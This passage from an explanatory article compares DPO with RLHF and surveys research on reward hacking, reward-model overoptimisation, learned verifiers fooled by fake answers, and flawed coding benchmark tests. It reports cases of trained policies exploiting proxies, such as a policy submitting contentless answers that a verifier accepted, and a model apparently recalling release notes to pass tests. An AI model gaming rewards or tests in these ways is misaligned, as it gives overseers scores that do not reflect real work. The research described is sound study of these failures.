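where π₀ is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another:

P(A over B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))).

The policy is the only adjustable part of this formula, so developers can fit it directly to the recorded choices. Suppose the starting policy gives responses A and B a probability of 10 per cent each, and the trained policy gives them 20 and 5 per cent. With β = 1, the implicit rewards for A and B are log 2 and log 0.5, or 0.69 and −0.69, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 80 per cent.

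DPO therefore still has a reward function, but the policy defines it. The reward class contains only the rewards implied by policies in the policy class. In RLHF, the designer chooses the two classes separately.

### Four cases

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when data are unlimited and training always finds the best fit, the effect of this difference depends on whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the best policy.

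The cup example illustrates all four combinations. Suppose 40 per cent of the cups are full, β is 1, and the robot goes fast on half of its trips before training. The owner's rewards for a fast trip are again 2 with an empty cup and −4 with a full one. The third column gives the share of empty-cup trips that the trained robot makes fast, and the fourth gives the same share for full-cup trips.

| Reward model detects fullness | Policy detects fullness | RLHF | DPO | Shi and colleagues' general result |
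|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 88%, 2% | 88%, 2% | Both are optimal |
| Yes | No | 40%, 40% | 54%, 54% | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | 54%, 54% | 88%, 2% | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | No | 54%, 54% | 54%, 54% | Either may win |

When only the reward model detects fullness, RLHF learns the correct rewards of 2 and −4. A fast trip loses 0.4 on average, so RLHF makes the robot slower. DPO fits the policy directly to the owner's choices, and that policy has to treat all cups alike. She picks the fast trip 54 per cent of the time, so DPO makes the robot slightly faster, even though that lowers its average reward.

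When only the policy can detect fullness, fitting a reward model first discards information that the policy could have used. DPO avoids this loss by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear rewards. When the true reward is outside the class, DPO can reduce the resulting extra error by lowering β, while RLHF cannot. But DPO's estimation error is proportional to d/(βn), where d is now the number of policy features, so a lower β requires more comparisons to keep this error from growing.

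When neither class is rich enough, the two methods tie if both classes contain the same rewards, as they do here. Otherwise, the result depends on which method learns the better reward function. An online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons between the current policy's responses, can beat both methods in some environments where they tie, but it can't always close the gap when only the policy class is too narrow.

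Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block of layers and the scoring layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was restricted, but lost to it when only the reward model was restricted. With both restricted, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. The experiments are small, but they vary the policy and reward model classes separately, which comparisons between finished chatbots rarely do.

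### When only a few features matter

RLHF and DPO can also differ when both classes are rich enough but data are limited. Shi and colleagues built a task with two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features, so most of the true weights are zero. A reward model can take advantage of this sparsity, but a DPO policy can't. It has to choose the first token partly by how good the second is likely to be, which depends on the starting policy and can involve all d features.

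They measured the average squared error in the reward gaps between the compared responses. Ignoring constants, the rates are:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| DPO | at least d/n, once n is of the order of d² |
| Reward model limited to k non-zero weights | at most k × log d / n |
| Reward model with a penalty on large weights | at most √(k × log d / n) |

With 10,000 features, of which ten matter, and 100,000 comparisons, the first two formulas give errors of 0.1 for DPO and about 0.0009 for the reward model. The lower limit on DPO's error is proven only for about 100 million comparisons or more. At a billion comparisons, the errors are about 0.00001 and 0.00000009, so DPO's is still 109 times as large.

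The method with that advantage finds the best set of k features, which can take far too long when d is large. The penalised fit is fast to compute, but its guarantee at a billion comparisons is only 0.0003, which is weaker than DPO's. It may do better in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove an advantage at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies.

Real rewards may also be less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which a good reward model used between 4.2 and 7.5 per cent of a pretrained network's features. With 10,000 features, that would reduce the ratio from 109 to between 1.4 and 2.6. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), who build on this theory in *DDO-RM*, also caution that the theory's strongest results depend on stylised constructions.

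The experiments are consistent with this. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, once as an ordinary reward model and once with DPO. As the data shrank, the ordinary reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward at judging both overall quality and safety.

### Is a reward simpler than a policy?

RLHF's success with language models is puzzling if the reward model and the policy are equally expressive. The same comparisons could train the policy directly, and fitting a reward model to them first can only lose information. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, under idealised conditions, the two methods give the same policy for any amount of data if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

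In their experiments, however, an online method that used a reward model beat ordinary DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. They trained Pythia language models to summarise posts, using the same comparisons and the same starting model for the policy and the reward model. In the online method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. This also improved policies already trained with ordinary DPO, without new human judgements.

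Swamy and colleagues attribute this to a generation–verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to detect walls and the exit to judge a path, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If the reward is simpler than the policy, it may take fewer comparisons to learn. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies.

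They tested several other explanations for the online method's advantage. Adding prompts nearly tripled its training data but barely improved the results, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come just from training on more examples. The advantage also persisted when all the comparisons came from the starting policy's own summaries. Much smaller reward models picked out good summaries almost as well as models the size of the policy, which would be expected if judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

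They then looked for tasks on which the advantage should disappear:

- With summaries of only two words, writing is hardly more complex than judging. The online method improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most, compared with a gap of 10 to 12 points in the tests with ordinary summaries.
- With ROUGE-L, a score for how many words match a human-written summary in the right order, judging requires knowing the human summary. Anyone who knows it can also write a perfect answer by copying it. The online method gave no improvement at all.

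Both results fit the explanation, though other causes are possible. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been unable to predict human summaries that it had no access to.

A more basic objection is that developers often use reward models at least as large as their policies. The usual argument that simple functions need less data assumes a small class of reward functions, but here that class is at least as large as the class of policies. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that large networks tend to learn simple functions first, so a simple reward may need few comparisons even when the class also contains very complicated ones. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this tendency but haven't agreed on one. If Swamy and colleagues are right, counting parameters exaggerates how much data a larger reward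 model needs, and the complexity of the true reward matters more.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish with enough data, since the comparisons would eventually determine the whole policy. In their experiments, the advantage stayed roughly constant as they varied the size of the data set. They take this to mean that even the full set was far too small to determine the policy, but the prediction remains unconfirmed.

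### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward from a scoring layer. The two can use the same language model, comparisons and loss, but earlier studies had found the implicit reward usually less accurate on new responses.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to one suggested reason. To score every correct response at least δ points above every incorrect one, the policy may need to raise the total probability of correct responses by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = 2 and β = 1, the factor is about 7.4. A policy that began with one correct response in a billion could recognise correct answers perfectly and still produce one only about once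 in 135 million attempts.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. On unseen networks, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 98.0 per cent for the explicit reward. Yet the model used for the implicit reward generated no correct routes. So a generation–verification gap doesn't by itself make an implicit reward inaccurate, although they didn't test Swamy and colleagues' claim that RLHF finds better policies.

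Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each reward generalises. An explicit reward depends on the network's internal summary of a response. If training raises the score of "I agree completely", it also tends to raise the score of "That's exactly my view", because their summaries are similar. An implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact tokens. Making one wording more likely takes probability away from other wordings, so a paraphrase of a good response can lose reward.

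To test this, they trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. With the original wordings, both were always right. With paraphrases, the explicit reward model was still always right, but the implicit one was right only about 2 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the implicit model had learned to prefer disagreement when the wording changed. As with the spinning robot arm, the reward model had learned a pattern that predicted the right answer in the training data but not outside it.

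The difference was less extreme with ordinary chat data. Across six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, explicit rewards were usually more accurate than implicit ones when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. But when the same models were tested on new subjects, mathematics and code, the implicit rewards were at least as accurate.

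## How do fixed and learned rewards hold up when a policy is trained hard against them?

Training favours any behaviour that earns a high reward, including behaviour that the reward function scores highly by mistake. A policy's training reward is usually a proxy for the true reward, whether people wrote it by hand or fitted it to data. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains proxy reward at the expense of the true reward.

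### When a proxy can't be exploited

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which proxy rewards are safe no matter how training proceeds. They call a proxy hackable if some policy has a higher proxy return than another policy but a lower true return. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

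One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot has to pick a fixed set of rooms, this proxy is unhackable. The kitchen adds at most 1 to the true reward, so a policy that scores at least 1 higher on the proxy can't score lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

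Ignoring differences in value can be harmless too. Suppose cleaning the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen.

These safe cases disappear once the robot can vary its routine at random. In the earlier example, the owner values every room at 1 and the proxy leaves out only the kitchen. If the robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on two days in five, it averages 1.4 in true reward and 0.4 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic averages 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

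The general reason is that expected return is linear, so a robot that chooses at random between two policies earns the weighted average of their returns under any reward. The best policy here cleans all three rooms, for a true reward of 3 and a proxy reward of 2, and the worst cleans none and earns nothing. Policy X earns 47 per cent of the best true reward but only 20 per cent of the best proxy reward. A robot that cleans the whole house one day in three and otherwise does nothing earns 33 per cent of both, so it beats X on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. Whenever a policy's two percentages differ, some mixture of the best and worst policies earns a percentage between them, and the two rewards rank that mixture and the policy in opposite orders. This is impossible only if the percentages match for every policy, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

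Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds for policies that can only randomise separately in each state, and can't make a random choice at the start and stick to it. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning roughly that it includes some policy along with every small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Restricting attention to policies that do well on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid this result, because both sets contain open sets.

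For any finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues state that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of this result, which originally required only two policies that behave differently. Two policies aren't enough if the true reward ranks one above the other, because a proxy that ranks them correctly is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses them is hackable, and one that ties them is constant across the set. The corrected version requires that the policies' discounted state-action visit counts, plotted as one point per policy, don't all lie on one line.

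A hackable proxy won't necessarily cause trouble. The definition counts every reversal, however slight, even between policies that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that happens to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would count against a dishwashing proxy. They accept that their definition may be too strict, but still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. The theorem also applies to hand-written rewards. A reward for one narrow task is a proxy for everything else its designer values, so keeping the task narrow doesn't make the reward safe.

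*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more lenient definition that also covers hand-written and learned proxies. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and hacking occurs only if a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true return than the base policy. By this standard, the cleaning robot is not hacking if it used to clean one room a day, because optimising the proxy for the attic and bedroom makes it clean at least two. This definition seems closer to what a designer worries about, but whether a proxy passes depends on how good the base policy was.

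### Fixed rewards and more capable agents

To see how often flawed rewards cause real failures, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine of them for four simulated environments. Their flaws are of three kinds:

- Weights: the proxy includes the right concerns but gives them the wrong importance.
- Concepts: the proxy measures a concern in a different way, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
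- Scope: the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time.

They trained agents on each proxy with neural networks of different sizes. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
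| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commuting time | Concepts | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Concepts | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No |
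| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concepts | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concepts | Yes |

Wrong weights did less damage than wrong concepts, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern. Pan and colleagues designed these rewards to be flawed, so five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

In the traffic task that rewards average speed, smaller networks learned to merge their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Only the larger networks found the strategy described earlier, holding cars on the ramp. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all ten might average 20 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine might average 25, which raises the average for all ten to 22.5 even though the waiting driver never gets to work.

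The sudden failures are a problem for anyone who tests small agents before training large ones. The proxy and the true reward can rise together up to a certain network size, with no sign in the results that a slightly larger network will find a different strategy. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but caused political damage, an attribute the proxy omitted, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

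Training time and the precision of an agent's actions can affect the true reward, as network size can. In Riverraid, with a proxy that undervalued smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the agent's true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. In a traffic task, finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

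Whether the insulin result is a failure depends on whose reward counts as true. The larger network reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the safer treatment cost more. They count this as a failure because they took the viewpoint of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. The insulin task that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired had the opposite flaw, because its reward put cost ahead of health.

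A high correlation between proxy and true reward did little to prevent exploitation. In most of the environments, the two were strongly correlated even for agents that exploited the proxy, although the correlation was lower late in training than at the start. Correlation measures how closely the two rewards move together across the behaviour a policy already produces, and an exploit can involve behaviour the policy has not yet produced.

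Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Each of the three detectors they reported scored at least 88 per cent on one of five tasks but below 60 per cent on another.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

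Reward models fail in a similar way, and researchers can measure the failure more precisely because they can vary the model's size and data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this with GPT-3 language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied over-optimisation, the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, who would have cost too much, and treated its "gold" scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The study kept 10 per cent of the pairs for testing and fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to the rest. It then optimised against these smaller models using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes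 n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

They measured how far each method moved the policy by its KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the new policy writes. Here π is the new policy and π₀ the starting one. For best-of-n, this works out as log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

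best-of-n: gain = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β log d).

The positive constants α and β depend on the reward model (this β is unrelated to the earlier ones). At small d, the α term dominates and the gold score rises. As d grows, the β term cancels the gain and then reverses it. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and falls back to zero at a divergence of 25. Halving β would double the peak gain and quadruple the KL divergence at which it occurs.

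Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then found that its predictions held for n up to 60,000. This makes the formula more credible than a curve fitted afterwards. The reinforcement-learning version doesn't fit near d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, so the improvement came from a smaller β, which delayed and reduced the decline. More data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, while going through the same data four times did not raise it.

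Gao and colleagues found that policy size mattered less than Pan and colleagues' results would suggest. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence that a more capable policy is no more likely to exploit a reward model.

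Random noise in the scores can't by itself explain the decline in true reward. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. For the decline to occur, errors must become larger or more common among the highest scores.

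The reward models in these experiments stayed frozen, but refitting them to the policy's new responses can delay the decline. A KL divergence penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The policy moved less far, but its gold score at any given divergence was no better. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with direct methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model.

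### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

It is like picking the tallest person from a crowd. If heights are normally distributed, the tallest of 10 people is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the tallest of 100 is 2.5 above, the tallest of 1,000 is 3.2 and the tallest of 10,000 is 3.9. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before because the expected maximum of N draws grows roughly as √(2 log N).

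In the theory, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and a fraction p of all responses suit any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best of those 2pM. The divergence sets a separate limit, since a policy that stays within K can't favour the best response strongly enough to gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. Together, with σ as the standard deviation of the true rewards, these give

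gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Aouad and colleagues also construct comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of this limit, even when judges make random errors, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Ignoring p and the constants, log M is 6.9 with 1,000 comparisons and 13.8 with 1,000,000. If the KL budget K doubles too, this thousandfold increase in data raises the gain by a factor of √(13.8/6.9) = √2, or about 41 per cent. If K stays at 6.9, the extra comparisons don't increase the gain. Raising K above log M adds no achievable gain and exposes the policy to over-optimisation, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

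To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true scores. They fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using from 600 to 300,000 of the larger model's comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gain in true score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this gain, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M.

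The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation, too close to the √log M curve to tell them apart. The log M curve fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy, but with noise-free labels √log M fitted the two larger proxies significantly better. The difference matters because under log M the same thousandfold increase would double the gain.

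The 41 per cent is also only a rough guide. The fitted curves include a constant that the simple formula omits, and a million comparisons is beyond the range of the experiments. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, without training a policy or using human labels. The theory assumes that a comparison contains no information about responses outside it, whereas a real reward model generalises to new ones. The main evidence for the law is therefore how well it fits the measurements.

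### When a mistake outscores the right answer

Collecting more comparisons doesn't change a fixed reward, but a pass-or-fail checker has an advantage over a reward model. A wrong answer that passes the checker earns 1, the same as a right answer, while a reward model can score a wrong answer higher than any right one.

Suppose a policy solves a mathematics problem once in 1,000 attempts, and once in 100,000 it produces a trick answer that is wrong but still rewarded. The checker gives both answers a reward of 1, while the reward model gives the right answer 1 and the trick answer 1.2. Both give every other response 0. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Lowering β trains the policy harder against the reward.

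| β | Right answers, checker | Right answers, reward model | Tricks, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 89% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 65% | 35% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

As a policy is trained harder against the reward model, the average score keeps rising, but the share of right answers rises and then collapses. With the checker instead, right answers stay 100 times as common as tricks, no matter how hard the policy is trained.

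That protection depends on the policy being able to solve the problem. If it starts with one right answer in 10 million attempts, the trick is 100 times as common as a right answer, and hard training against the checker leads the policy to use the trick 99 per cent of the time. Some fixed rewards also lack this protection. Average speed on a highway is a graded score, so a bad strategy can score higher than a good one, as Pan and colleagues found.

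### Checkers and learned verifiers

Developers who train language models for mathematics have to choose between these risks. They can use either written rules or a model, called a learned verifier, to decide whether an answer matches the reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods, first on stored answers and then as rewards in training.

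The stored answers came from four collections of mathematics problems. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and it agreed almost perfectly with people on a sample. When three widely used rule-based checkers accepted an answer, they were right more than 99 per cent of the time. But on average they accepted only 86 per cent of the correct answers, and 78 per cent in the hardest collection. Rules can fail to match equivalent answers, such as 3 hours and 180 minutes, or 0.5π and 90°. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47 per cent of correct answers.

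Checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the harder problems that only stronger models solve, which have more complicated answers. A fixed checker may therefore become less suitable as the policy improves.

They combined the two methods in a hybrid. The checker goes first, and its acceptance is final. The learned verifier sees only the answers that the checker rejected. This recovers some of the lost correct answers and keeps most of the checker's reliability. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each reward and recorded its best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

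| Reward used in training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Checker | 55.0 |
| Checker, then a general language model | 57.3 |
| Checker, then the same model fine-tuned to verify answers | 55.6 |

The general language model added 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. Fine-tuning made it better at verifying stored answers, since it accepted more of the correct ones and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong, but it also made it a worse reward. After about 450 rounds of training, the rewards it gave the policy jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy fell, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to submit answers that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content.

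Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers directly with 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 problems. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before deciding were easy to fool. In the worst result they highlight, a small mathematics model accepted 78 per cent of one kind of fake. Larger models were usually harder to fool. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2 per cent of the fakes on average, while a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12 per cent. A verifier called xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted almost none. Letting a judge write before it decides widens its function class, as discussed earlier, but it also gives a fake answer more text to influence.

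When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, the verifier's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and performance didn't collapse. This result is promising, but it comes from one policy and one data set. The general model that worked well in the hybrid also accepted many of the fakes, even though the policy never exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy was too weak to find the flaws. If so, a stronger policy could fail suddenly with the same verifier, much as Pan and colleagues' larger networks did.

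They advise using a checker alone where it accepts nearly all correct answers, using a hybrid elsewhere, and preferring verifiers that give a direct verdict. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which compared a checker with 13 learned verifiers, also found that a strong learned verifier matters most when answers are hard to verify.

### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

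The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the model it came from but led to a worse policy, and Tien and colleagues' robots failed even though their reward models were over 90 per cent accurate. But in Lee and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, more accurate reward models led to better policies.

One likely reason for the difference is how far each policy moved from the behaviour in its reward model's data. Lee and colleagues started from a policy that had already learned from demonstrations of the task, so fine-tuning may not have taken it far. Tien and colleagues' robots reached speeds well outside the range in their reward model's data. A reward model's accuracy on stored examples is a reasonable guide to how well it will score a policy only if the policy still behaves like those examples.

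Including more failures in the data should help. Most recordings of real robots show successes, so Lee and colleagues turned some into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A clip of a robot picking up a cup, for example, might become a failed attempt to open a drawer. They also cut successful videos short to show partial progress. This produced 54,135 examples and improved the accuracy of the reward models. But the researchers chose these failures, and a policy trained hard against the reward may find failures they did not include.

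### Rubric rewards

Most writing has no reference answer for a verifier to check against. A rubric reward instead scores a response against a list of criteria, often specific to one prompt. A language model checks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted total of those criteria. For a letter of condolence, the rubric might give 2 points for mentioning the dead person by name, 1 for offering specific help and 1 for avoiding stock phrases.

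A rubric reward can fail in the ways that both fixed and learned rewards do, because somebody writes the criteria in advance and a learned judge applies them. A letter could meet all three criteria and still be tactless, because the rubric has no criterion for tact. Or the judge could give credit for specific help when the letter only says "anything you need". The total is also a weighted sum, so one criterion can't depend on another unless somebody writes a separate criterion for the combination.

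Revising the rubric during training doesn't necessarily solve this. In the *EvoRS* writing experiments described earlier, signs of exploitation grew under both fixed and changing rubrics.

### Hand-written tests that check the wrong thing

Code seems to be the best case for a fixed reward, because a checker can run the program. But unit tests also contain mistakes, and two OpenAI audits show how common these can be. Both audits examined benchmarks, which measure finished models, so they don't show how many mistakes there are in the tests developers use for training, though those tests work the same way.

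SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each with tests that a correct solution should pass. Before its release, experts had already reviewed the problems to remove faulty ones. The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covered 138 problems that one of its models, o3, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 per cent of them:

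- 35.5 per cent had tests that demanded a particular implementation. In one, the tests required a function with a specific name that the description never mentioned.
- 18.8 per cent had tests for features outside the description. In one, the tests covered three separate faults, but the description mentioned only one.
- 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

The audit covered problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. The 59.4 per cent amounts to 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full 500, and the rest of the benchmark may contain more such problems.

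A policy trained on such tests would often get no reward for correct work, yet could be rewarded for guessing or remembering what the tests required. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the model's written reasoning contained details from the software's release notes, including the name of a parameter that the tests required.

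OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which classed 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks as unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents.

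Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review in 4.1 per cent. Overly lenient tests are less common than overly strict ones, which withhold the reward from some good programs, but they could do more harm in training. If an unfinished program already gets full reward, the policy gains nothing by finishing it.
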